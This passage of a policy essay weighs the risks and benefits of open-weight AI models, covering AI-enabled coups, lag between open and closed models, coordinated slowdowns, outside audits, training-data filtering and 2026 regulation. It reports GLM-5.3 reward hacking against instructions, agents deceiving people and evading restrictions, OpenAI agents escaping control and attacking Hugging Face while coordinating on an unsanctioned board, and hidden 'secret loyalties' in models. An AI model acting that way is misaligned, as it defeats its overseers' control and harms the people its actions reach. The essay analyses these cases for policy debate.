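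This is close to the worst-case test that Tse and colleagues recommend, and other developers should probably copy it. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and an outside group with a better method or more data might elicit more capability from the model than OpenAI's researchers did. The result also depends partly on the moving baseline, because gpt-oss looked less risky next to the open models that rivals had already published. The study is good evidence that releasing gpt-oss added little danger in August 2025, but it provides little evidence about a model as strong as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

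### Accidents

Open models can also cause unintended harm, for example when fine-tuning for a harmless purpose weakens a model's safety training or when many products share one model's flaw. Tse and colleagues count both among the risks that open release increases.

Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to answer with code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. This is reward hacking, or getting the desired result by breaking the rules of the task. In a test, it makes the score unreliable. If a company lets the model manage its servers, the same habit could lead it to ignore a restriction that protects customers' data. Irregular advises companies to test how well such a model obeys limits before giving it more freedom. Closed models need this test too, but their developers can also watch for problems across all users and correct them.

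### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. Open weights may make this more likely because nobody could switch off every copy of a dangerous open model, and some people would run it without restrictions, carelessly or on purpose.

Tse and colleagues nevertheless left loss of control out of their list of added risks, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. This conclusion benefits Z.ai, but it fits the incidents so far. The models that attacked Hugging Face were closed, and their developer was running them itself. Reuters found at least 20 studies in which AI agents built on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions, according to The Straits Times. Reuters found no evidence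 that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, as agents at American companies have.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because some incidents with open models may go unreported. A closed developer can search its records for an escaped agent, as OpenAI did in July, but nobody watches every private copy of GLM-5.3. A better reason to expect the first serious loss of control at a closed company is that closed companies have the strongest models and the most chips to run them on.

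Alexander takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously but thinks open models add little to it. Nobody yet knows how to align very capable AI, so he doubts that hobbyists would be undoing a solution the big companies had found. If the companies do find one, he expects their models to stay about six months ahead, which would give aligned AI time to warn people and prepare defences against a dangerous open model.

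He was more worried in 2016, when OpenAI planned to publish its work. At the time he assumed that powerful AI would be a clever algorithm, so anyone who had it could improve it and compete with the leading companies. But progress turned out to take so much computing power that few people who download a model could build a better one.

His reply depends on open models staying about six months behind the leading models, and on the leading models being trustworthy enough to help. If the companies fail to align their models, the open models will be a small part of the problem.

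### Whether to wait for a warning

Alexander thinks open weights probably won't be sustainable in the long run, but he doesn't want to campaign for restrictions now. He argues that governments rarely pay to prevent a disaster before it happens but act forcefully once it has begun. He concludes that people who warn about AI should use their limited influence only on dangers where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

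A takeover by superhuman AI would come without warning, because a clever system would hide its intentions until it was ready. If hackers used open models to cause billions of dollars of damage, though, Alexander expects governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. Meanwhile, supporters of open models would have a fair chance to prove that defenders can keep up, and he thinks the potential benefits are large enough to justify giving them that chance.

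Biological attacks are a harder case. Alexander points out that the median known attack by a non-state group killed no one. He also expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack would probably be small, and governments would react to it.

Alexander acknowledges the strongest objection, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack in time to serve as a warning. As an example with invented numbers, suppose AI's effectiveness doubles every four months. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective would take about nine doublings, or three years. If someone attempted an AI-assisted attack once every five years on average, the chance of a warning in that time would be only about 45%. With two attempts a year, it would be above 99%.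 Alexander thinks AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which would bring the warning sooner.

Waiting also has a drawback that he doesn't discuss. After an attack with an open model, a government could stop new releases, but it couldn't recall the models that developers had already published. This may be tolerable in cybersecurity, because defenders can run the same model and fix much of what it finds. In biology, the first serious attack could come from a model that is already too dangerous to release, and that model would remain available during the years it took to build defences.

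## Could open models stop a small group from using AI to take power?

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can take them back. This makes misuse by criminals harder to stop, but it could also prevent a government or company from keeping powerful AI to itself. The most serious fear about concentrated power is that a small group will use superior AI to seize control of a country, or to make its existing control permanent. AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?* says that wide access makes misuse by members of the public more likely, while tight control makes misuse by those in power more likely. Open models can reduce misuse by those in power only if they are good enough to make a difference against the best closed models.

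### How a small group could take power

Anyone who wants to overthrow a government normally needs a lot of help. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep the state running, so the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in their 2025 report AI-Enabled Coups that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of those soldiers and officials.

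They described three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into their systems, so that military robots pass every security test and later turn on the government. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and use it to gain power until they could stage a coup.

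Open models would help most against a group with exclusive access to capable AI, because people outside the group would have capable AI too. They would help less against AI models with secret loyalties. Researchers can practise finding hidden behaviour in open models, and a government can examine an open-weight model before using it. But how well today's tools find hidden behaviour depends heavily on how it was trained into the model, and an open-weight model released without its training data could itself have a secret loyalty.

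Open models do almost nothing to stop a leader who replaces his soldiers with machines. They might even help him, because a closed provider could refuse the work or cut him off, but nobody can do either if he runs an open model himself. Laws that limit what the armed forces may automate would do more.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to share their best systems with several parties, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Governments could use an open model as one of their sources of AI, with the advantage that its developer couldn't withdraw it.

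### One leading project or several

Open models matter less if several companies already keep one another in check. *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2024) considers what would happen if the US government merged the country's leading AGI projects or closed all but one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.

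A single project would have more power than any of several rivals. It would have no competitor with both the expertise to notice its wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. Without rivals, it wouldn't have to sell its best systems, so the public might get only weaker ones. It would probably also grow closer to the government, because a president can work more closely with one project than with five. The government could set rules, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But the project would offer good products only as long as those rules lasted, whereas competition forces rival companies to offer them.

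The main arguments for a single project are that American companies would stop racing one another and that its weights would be easier to protect from theft. Davidson and Hadshar think the overall benefit is uncertain, because China might respond by speeding up its own work and a larger prize would attract more serious attempts at theft. Their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it concentrates power, but they hold this view loosely, and it depends on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. One reader replied that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Another thought a merger would slow progress a lot, which would be an advantage if people need more time to make AI safe.

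This reasoning supports having several companies at the frontier, whether or not any of them publishes weights. Open models add protection when a government can pressure all the companies at once. In the summer of 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its two strongest models. It also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026). Officials were worried about what the models could do, but a government that wanted to weaken its opponents could use similar powers. The opponents could still run any open model they had downloaded, provided they had chips that the government couldn't seize.

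### What a four-month lag is worth

Suppose the length of the tasks that AI can do doubles every D months, and open models trail the leader by L months. The leader is then L/D doublings ahead, so its models can do tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as open models can. Mozilla used this formula to estimate a 1.74-fold advantage.

The table uses a lag of four months. The last column adds three months, an invented figure, for the time the leader uses a model internally before releasing it.

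| Doubling time | Advantage of the leader's released models | Advantage including unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 11 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

If the best open model can do a job that takes a person one day, the leader's released model can do a two-day job at the slowest of these rates and a sixteen-day job at the fastest. The lag is four months in every row, so measuring it only in months would miss this difference.

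The lag could also grow if the leader uses its own models to speed up its research and open developers can't keep pace. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and the length of task that each side's models can complete doubles every four months, so the leader's models can complete tasks twice as long. If the leader's doubling time then falls to two months while the open developers' stays at four, the leader gains four doublings over the next eight months and the open developers gain two. The leader's advantage in task length grows from twofold to eightfold, but the lag grows only from four months to six.

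Distillation can help weaker developers catch up. Dario Amodei, in Anthropic's July reply to the industry letter, says it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it. Distillation requires answers from the stronger model, however, so a company that kept its best model to itself would also cut its rivals off from one of the main ways of catching up.

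Davidson and Hadshar suggest a limit based on computing power instead of time. The government would require the leading project to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. Effective computing power counts better training methods as well as more chips. If it grew tenfold in a year, rivals could get models about a year old. If it grew tenfold in two months, they could get models two months old, so faster progress wouldn't automatically increase the leader's advantage. The weights would go only to other AI projects, though, so the public would benefit indirectly at best.

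### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares one copy of each model, but power also depends on how many copies each side can run. A company with a hundred times as many chips as its critics can run about a hundred times as many copies of the same model. Extra copies can't fully make up for a weaker model, because a hundred copies of a model that can't plan a month-long project may all fail at it in the same way. The leading companies are likely to have both the better model and more chips.

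A longer task length also does not translate directly into power. A twofold advantage could be decisive if it let one side break into a military network that the other could only probe, but even a sixteenfold advantage might not be enough to make soldiers obey or factories produce weapons faster.

People resisting a coup also don't need to match the plotters at everything. They may begin with the courts, much of the army and most of the public on their side. Journalists could use an open model a few months old to search leaked records, and officials could use it to check the advice they get from a government system. Open models are therefore more promising for noticing a seizure of power early than for defeating one by force.

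### Warning time

Scott Alexander treats the lag between closed and open models as protection, because it would give aligned AI about six months to prepare people for a dangerous open model. But a group planning to take power could use the same six months, when nobody else would have AI as good as its own. A lag long enough to make open models safe would therefore also make them a weaker check on that group.

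Others think open models would be no check at all once AI began to improve itself quickly. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, a 2025 post, criticises well-known forecasts for ignoring open models, which were then about a year behind the frontier. AI 2027, the best-known of these forecasts, ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on it, replied that a year's lag while AI is improving itself quickly "means irrelevance". He said a minor company might publish a model in 2028 as good as the leaders' models from early 2027, but by then the leaders would have large numbers of superintelligent systems working in the economy and the military. He expected these systems, especially if they had access to American intelligence data, to find any terrorist group that tried to build a biological weapon with the open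 model.

Kokotajlo was answering a question about terrorism, but his answer is alarming when applied to a coup. AI systems that could find almost any terrorist group could probably also find almost any opposition group, and a year-old model would do little to help the opposition hide.

Kokotajlo wasn't confident in this claim, which depends on how quickly AI can improve itself. When the post's writer asked for supporting research, Kokotajlo pointed to his own team's forecasts and said hardly anyone had thought seriously about the question. By the formula above, a one-year lag gives the leader an eightfold advantage if task length doubles every four months, and a more than 4,000-fold advantage if it doubles every month.

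### Open weights and a slowdown

A leading AI company can use part of its lead for safety work. A company four months ahead of its rivals can do a three-month safety check and stay in front, but a company two months ahead can't. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, warned that some kinds of openness could tighten competition just as advanced AI arrives, making it more likely that no company can win while using a safety method that slows it down. Open models that follow closely behind the leaders would do more to limit the leaders' power, but would also leave them less time to be careful.

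The companies could avoid this by slowing down together. "Pacing the Frontier", an appeal published by employees of the leading companies on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to help develop the means to do so. It asks only for preparation, not for a slowdown now, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, which reprints the text. The signatories fear that companies will soon automate AI research and that models will then improve faster than people can understand or control them. They say competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the appeal, and OpenAI said it hoped to work on the tools with the open-source community and other companies.

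The appeal doesn't mention open weights, but they would make a slowdown harder to enforce. Training a frontier model takes a building full of chips, which inspectors could probably find. Improving a finished model can take far fewer chips. A commenter on the 2025 post cites a small model that became competitive with frontier models at school mathematics after about $4,500 of extra training, although it remained terrible at everything else. Z.ai's improvements to GLM-5.3 also came entirely from further training, at much greater expense. With public weights, anyone with enough chips can try further training, and inspectors wouldn't know who had a copy.

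Open developers could also carry on while the leaders waited. At their current pace, they would close a four-month lag in about four months and then move ahead. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Since most of the strongest open models come from China, an agreement with Beijing would cover most open developers. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and signed the appeal, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

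Models that are already public wouldn't break an agreement to stop training larger ones. But people would use them for longer before anything better was available to defend against them. The 2025 post argues that a slowdown could therefore reduce the chance that companies lose control of their AI while raising the risk from dangers that less capable models can create, such as biological weapons.

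### Who would enforce it?

A slowdown in AI development would itself concentrate power. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are and what they are used for, and someone would need the authority to shut projects down. A government with that authority could exempt its own projects. If AI companies also kept their best models to themselves during the slowdown, a few insiders could have exclusive access to superior AI for years, which would make a coup easier.

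People who want the option of a slowdown disagree about who should decide. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the appeal, wants democratic processes to set the pace and says the public first needs much more information about what companies are training. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws instead called on the companies to agree on a framework among themselves immediately. That might be faster, but it would leave the decision with the companies whose power open models are supposed to limit. Critics already suspect these companies of using safety to keep out competitors, a charge The Next Web calls unproven.

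AI 2040: Plan A, a later scenario by Kokotajlo's team, proposes slowing AI down while spreading its power widely and keeping the process reversible. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of work on alignment. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries, rather than one project, would continue to develop AI slowly.

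*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, praises it for giving the public access to AI as capable as what insiders have and for letting outsiders see how companies train it. But it objects that the deal has no procedure for making decisions. This gap is serious because if the parties disagreed about whether a new model was safe, whoever settled the dispute would control the most important technology in the world.

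Open models could limit an enforcer's control over AI during a slowdown, because the enforcer couldn't take away models that people already had. For the same reason, part of the slowdown would be unenforceable. How much AI it is acceptable to leave outside the enforcer's control depends on whether the enforcer or the uncontrolled models are more dangerous, and people who support a slowdown can reasonably disagree about that.

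### Authoritarian states

Authoritarian governments can download open models like anyone else. The 2025 post raises concerns about North Korea, Iran and Russia, which may never train a frontier model but have armies, skilled hackers and some computing power. A ban on exporting closed models would not stop them from using open models they have already downloaded.

Repression may not require a frontier model either. Suppose a government wants AI to read every message that 10 million people send. If each person sends 50 messages a day of about 100 tokens each, that is 50 billion tokens a day. At $0.40 per million tokens, the mid-2026 price of a model as good as GPT-4, that would cost about $20,000 a day. A closed provider could refuse the work or close the account, but a government using an open model would need only the chips to run it.

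Open models also help the people such governments threaten. Dissidents can run a small model on their own machine without sending their questions to a company. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, treats open models as a hedge for countries that depend on American AI and could lose access to closed models. It acknowledges that adversaries would have the same open models, and takes this as a further reason to give defenders access to frontier AI. Nobody seems to have measured whether governments or their opponents gain more from open models.

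China needs open release much less than smaller states do, because it can train strong models itself. If, as Amodei argues, China could train its most dangerous model in secret, that limits what any policy on open weights can achieve. He expects chip controls to do more, since he thinks China can't build models more powerful than America's without American chips. He also thinks Beijing might cooperate on safety tests, because preventing biological attacks is in its interest too.

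But if chip controls worked, they would widen the lead of American companies and the American government over everyone else, including American citizens. Americans who worry about a coup at home would then have even more reason to want strong open models from American or European developers, because Chinese open models would have fallen further behind.

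## Are there safer ways to get the same benefits?

Several proposals aim to keep the benefits of open weights at a lower risk. They include letting outsiders study closed models, attaching conditions to release, making open models harder to misuse, and sharing the cost of building them. The main tests are how much power each proposal gives people outside the leading companies and how much it widens safety research, and few do well on both.

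### Studying closed models without publishing them

Under structured access, a developer gives chosen researchers more access to a model than the public gets, on certain conditions. It might let them fine-tune the model, switch off its safeguards, or run calculations on the weights using the developer's computers. In principle, researchers could then do most of the white-box research that people now do on open models, and do it on more capable models. They never receive the weights, so they can't pass them on.

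Outsiders can also learn things from a company's records that they couldn't learn from a downloaded model. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and published reports in August. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to figure out the test's scoring system. The evidence for this was in the traffic between OpenAI's agents.

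But METR and Redwood were investigating an attack that the victim had already made public. A company whose problem wasn't public would feel much less pressure to let outside investigators in.

Some companies have promised to let outsiders in earlier. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement with no formal enforcement. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in outside auditors, and have an independent committee of its board review their reports.

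A draft bill in Congress by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would go further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Companies with frontier models and more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Companies that didn't comply could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, the bill would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build models.

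These arrangements differ in who controls them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsiders | Can the company refuse? | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | The company | Yes | Whatever the agreement allows |
| Auditors under the Accord | Presumably the company | Yes, since the Accord is voluntary | Reports go to a committee of the board |
| Auditors under the draft bill | The company, from licensed auditors | No | A safety plan, and the risks assessed before each release |
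| Published weights | Nobody | No | Whatever the researcher finds |

An auditor whom a company picks and pays has a reason to avoid upsetting it. A public body could reduce this problem by assigning auditors. A right to publish findings would also help, perhaps after a short delay so that the company can fix any security flaw. Without that right, an outsider who finds something embarrassing may be able to report it only to the company.

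Structured access would probably do more than open weights to widen the range of subjects that outsiders study. Letting a few university teams analyse records of real conversations, with users' privacy protected, might allow research on dependence on chatbots that another hundred open models would not. But companies would choose the teams, and they may choose people who already agree with them.

Structured access spreads very little power. A researcher with access still can't run the model after the company withdraws it, or use it for work that the company forbids. This is still what Andy Konwinski calls the "permissioned frontier", with more people admitted. Structured access might, however, help against secret loyalties, because outsiders could check the company's own systems for them.

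### Testing before release

Amodei wants governments to test all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The argument for a common test is that developers now decide for themselves which models are safe to publish. As Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with minimal evaluation. The more careful company then loses customers without making the public safer.

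Testing an open model has to include deliberately retraining it to cause harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Bengio and colleagues make such testing a research priority. Tse and colleagues say developers should also test again whenever they change a model's training methods or its ability to use tools. GLM-5.3, for example, has the same base model as GLM-5.2 but is much better at hacking.

Whoever set the pass mark for a compulsory test would gain the power to decide which models the public could have. A government could abuse that power, for example by failing a model that its opponents relied on. Publishing the criteria in advance and limiting the test to a few grave dangers, such as biological weapons, would make abuse harder. A national test also couldn't stop a foreign developer from posting its weights online, though it could discourage local companies from hosting them.

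### Delaying a release

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

A short delay in publishing an open model takes little power away from the public. If open models trail the leader's released models by four months, and the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, the leader's models can do tasks twice as long as open models can. That advantage rises to about 2.2 times if the open developer waits two weeks before publishing, 3.4 times if it waits three months, and 16 times if it waits a year.

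How much a delay improves safety depends on whether defenders get the model first and how they use the time. Two weeks is enough for a large software company to fix some urgent flaws, but not for every small hospital to install the fixes. A delay also doesn't make safeguards last, and outside developers published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

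In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a detailed framework for deciding when an open release is acceptable. It has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the model after release.

The thresholds have no numbers. Instead, Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and who will be able to oversee them.
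- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm with it, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model itself.
- **Enabling capability:** the most harmful thing a well-equipped group could get it to do.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can resist the harm and recover from it.

The first three factors determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release creates more danger than society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish one year but acceptable later if DNA manufacturers started checking every order.

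The framework is sensible, but it treats "the receiving society" as a single society, whereas a published model reaches every society at once. A country with well-protected banks and hospitals might cope easily with a model that does serious damage in a poorer one. A cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared countries, which might rule out many releases.

The developer then puts the model in one of three zones.

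| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for altered versions | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra precautions | Releases in stages, or limits access to vetted researchers, approved users or a hosted service |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones release and evaluates the model again |

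If a developer publishes a model that later turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can only suggest measures to limit the harm. They also admit that the yellow zone is harder to manage for open models than for closed ones. Estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open models because they depend on whether the safety training survives fine-tuning, and Tse and colleagues want developers who use these estimates to disclose that uncertainty.

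The framework's biggest weakness is that the developer evaluates its own model. Tse and colleagues recommend an outside audit most strongly for open models that exceed the best closed ones. Models roughly level with the frontier would undergo standardised tests, and those well below it would need only lighter checks. The best open models trail by several months, so hardly any so far would have fallen in the strictest tier. Like CAISI's four-month lag, a comparison with the closed frontier can understate the risk.

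Releasing a model's weights only to approved users is a compromise way to spread power. Those users get nearly all the benefits of an open model and can keep their copies whatever the developer later decides. But the developer chooses whom to approve, and one approved user could leak the weights to everyone.

### Publishing older models

A closed company could also publish its models after replacing them with better ones. The company would lose less revenue, and defenders would have had months to prepare.

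The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a bargain with the leading AI companies, which want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including distillation by Chinese rivals. Under the proposal, Congress would grant the protection only to companies that promised to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The schedule matters because developers can't plan around one-off American releases.

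The institute acknowledges that a suitable model must be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and not so valuable that releasing it would harm the company. It thinks such models exist but that the range is narrow. The range is narrow because the lag is short. If Chinese open models are four to seven months behind, an American company would have to publish a model within about that time of launching it, because after that the public could already download something as good.

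A model that no longer leads could still be very useful to researchers. If OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights, for example, outsiders could look for the causes of emergent misalignment in the model where researchers first noticed it. Plenty of more capable open models already exist, so the marginal risk would probably be small. According to the institute, the leading companies don't publish their older models partly because they fear distillation. That is a weaker reason to withhold a model that rivals have already overtaken.

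### Models that never learned the dangerous material

Some researchers try to make the open model itself safer by removing dangerous text from its training data. Training a model to refuse questions about viruses hides knowledge that the model still has, and further training can bring it out. A model that was never trained on the material has much less knowledge to recover. Bengio and colleagues call careful filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

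In the best-known study, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological risks and trained models on the rest. Casper and colleagues report that the multi-step filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. It greatly reduced what the models knew about the dangerous topics. According to Tse and colleagues, models trained on filtered data resist harmful fine-tuning far better than models that developers try to make safe after training, and they do just as well on unrelated tasks.

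The method also threw out many harmless documents, which is hard to avoid when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose 1,000 documents in a collection of a million are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly removes 1% of the others would discard 990 dangerous documents and 9,990 harmless ones. About nine in ten of the discarded documents would be harmless, and ten dangerous ones would still get through. A second, more careful filter could recover many of the harmless ones with little extra computation, because it would need to check only the 10,980 documents that the first had flagged.

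Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that filtering training data was ineffective for gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering seems to work better for removing a whole field of science than a narrow topic or a general tendency such as rudeness. Nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it is given, for instance through a search tool.

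Filtering training data is unlikely to solve the problem of hacking. The knowledge needed to attack a program is mostly the same as the knowledge needed to write or repair one, so a model without it would be a poor programmer. Dangerous biology is easier to separate, because most users never ask about dangerous viruses. This is fortunate, since biology is also where defenders need the most time and where waiting for a first attack is riskiest. Filtering out dangerous biology would mainly hurt legitimate biologists and safety researchers who want to study what dangerous knowledge does to a model.

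Other methods change the model during or after training. "Unlearning" aims to remove knowledge from a finished model, but Tse and colleagues cite tests in which a very small amount of further training on unrelated material restored it. Newer methods train a model so that certain abilities sit in a separate part, or module, which the developer can leave out of the public version. If this worked on large models, a developer could publish most of a model and give the biology module only to approved laboratories. So far researchers have shown it only on small models.

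Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open models. The problems fall into five groups: choosing training data, making models resist tampering, testing what tampering can achieve, releasing models in stages, and tracing where models and their altered versions end up. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training, so the realistic aim is to make this so laborious that few people bother. That would still help, since fewer criminals could carry out a laborious attack than an easy one, but one capable group could do the work and share the result.

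Filtering preserves more of the benefits of open release than the other proposals do. Anyone could still download, keep, study and adapt the model for nearly every purpose without asking permission. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the US government should make developing safer open-weight models a national priority. This would be a good use of public money, because an open developer pays for filtering that benefits everyone.

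### Sharing the cost

Even a safe open model needs someone to fund its training. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert proposes a consortium of companies that depend on open models. He thinks many companies would pay a tenth of the cost of a near-frontier model, or a fiftieth if enough of them joined. For a $2 billion model, that would be $200 million or $40 million each. Anyone could use the published weights for free, so members would need some extra reward. Lambert suggests giving them a say in decisions such as model size, and early access so they could build tools before everyone else.

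Lambert's instinct is that a consortium would fail, because training a good model takes a tightly focused team with its own vision, and a consortium would have to please many members at once. A reader added that members would race to build private improvements on the shared model, leaving the public version as a bare starting point. That seems less damaging than it sounds, since most users of open models want a strong starting point. Lambert still thinks rising costs will eventually force companies to cooperate. Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition is an early attempt, but a single company is paying for it.

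A consortium would spread power only as widely as its membership. If the members were large software companies, they would get models more cheaply and have a stronger position against OpenAI and Anthropic, while universities and poorer countries would still depend on whatever the members chose to publish. Even so, a model that fifty companies paid for would be harder to withdraw than one that depends on a single chief executive.

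The research commons that Konwinski proposes would be closer to a public institution. It would need computing power, talent and access to the best existing models. Governments, companies and philanthropists would fund it. He compares it to the early internet, which computing and telecoms companies could have turned into a closed system. It stayed open because individuals such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee built shared foundations that anyone could use.

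The comparison with internet protocols is encouraging but imperfect, because writing a protocol took skill and persuasion, whereas training a frontier model takes billions of dollars, and so does training the next one. The commons would do better at widening research than at spreading power. Its researchers could publish without a company's permission and would have enough computing power to test ideas on large models. But its budget would be smaller than those of the leading companies, so it would be unlikely to produce models that could compete with theirs.

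Public money could also help in a cheaper way, by paying for academics to run the largest open models. A week with Kimi K3 costs about $9,000, so a $10 million fund would buy about 1,100 weeks, enough to run 21 machines for a year. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Canada's 2026 national strategy moves in this general direction. It backs open-source AI as an alternative to depending on a few proprietary systems, alongside investment in domestic computing power for businesses and researchers, according to Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026).

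### The rules in December 2026

The EU AI Act is binding. It exempts general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, but not models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. Developers of those models must evaluate and attack-test them, report serious incidents and keep them secure, even if they publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice, which the EU finished in July 2025, sets out how to comply, and Mistral has reportedly committed to it. The code also covers people who adapt models. Tse and colleagues note that anyone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks becomes its provider, with a provider's duties.

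The EU therefore comes closest to holding open and closed models to the same tests. But Özcan and colleagues point out that developers can hardly monitor misuse after publishing a model, so the code relies on precautions before release and clear warnings to users.

US federal oversight of new models is voluntary and mostly excludes open ones. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for review. On 4 August officials told the companies that Chinese open-weight models wouldn't be subject to testing, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. American open-weight models are reportedly exempt too (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that the voluntary process covered only closed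 American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills, and that open models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. All of these reports rely on unnamed sources, and the government hasn't said that it will publish the framework.

The exemption matters less for Chinese models, because the government couldn't have made Z.ai or Moonshot submit them. CAISI can still download and test these models, as it did with GLM-5.3 in September, but only after publication, when a bad result can warn defenders but can't stop the release. The government has given up a real opportunity with American open models, which officials could have asked to see before release. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the administration wants to support American open-source AI and that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours.

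Congress is also more interested in promoting American open models than in restricting them. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, advanced on 1 September. It would promote the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an opinion piece in Chinese state media, calls this a double standard. The criticism is self-interested but has some merit, because warnings about security flaws would be more useful if they covered every model that has them.

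In November two groups of House Republicans published a report on American companies' reliance on Chinese open models. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) says the report is vague about specific security risks but right to recommend that the United States build up its own open models. He notes that in August 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The companies the committees questioned were already taking precautions. DoorDash, for example, treats everything its models produce as untrusted.

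So far there is more encouragement than money. In August the White House published a list of 15 critical technologies that left out open-weight AI (Stan, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, 2026). Its new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October, or around the start of February 2027 (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

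China's 2023 rules cover both open and closed AI services, but Özcan and colleagues found that they deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with dangerous capabilities. In its guidance, the national standards committee TC260 asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and state which uses they prohibit. The export ban the Ministry of Commerce proposed in October could matter far more, because officials could use it to hold back the strongest Chinese models whether or not they had passed a safety test.
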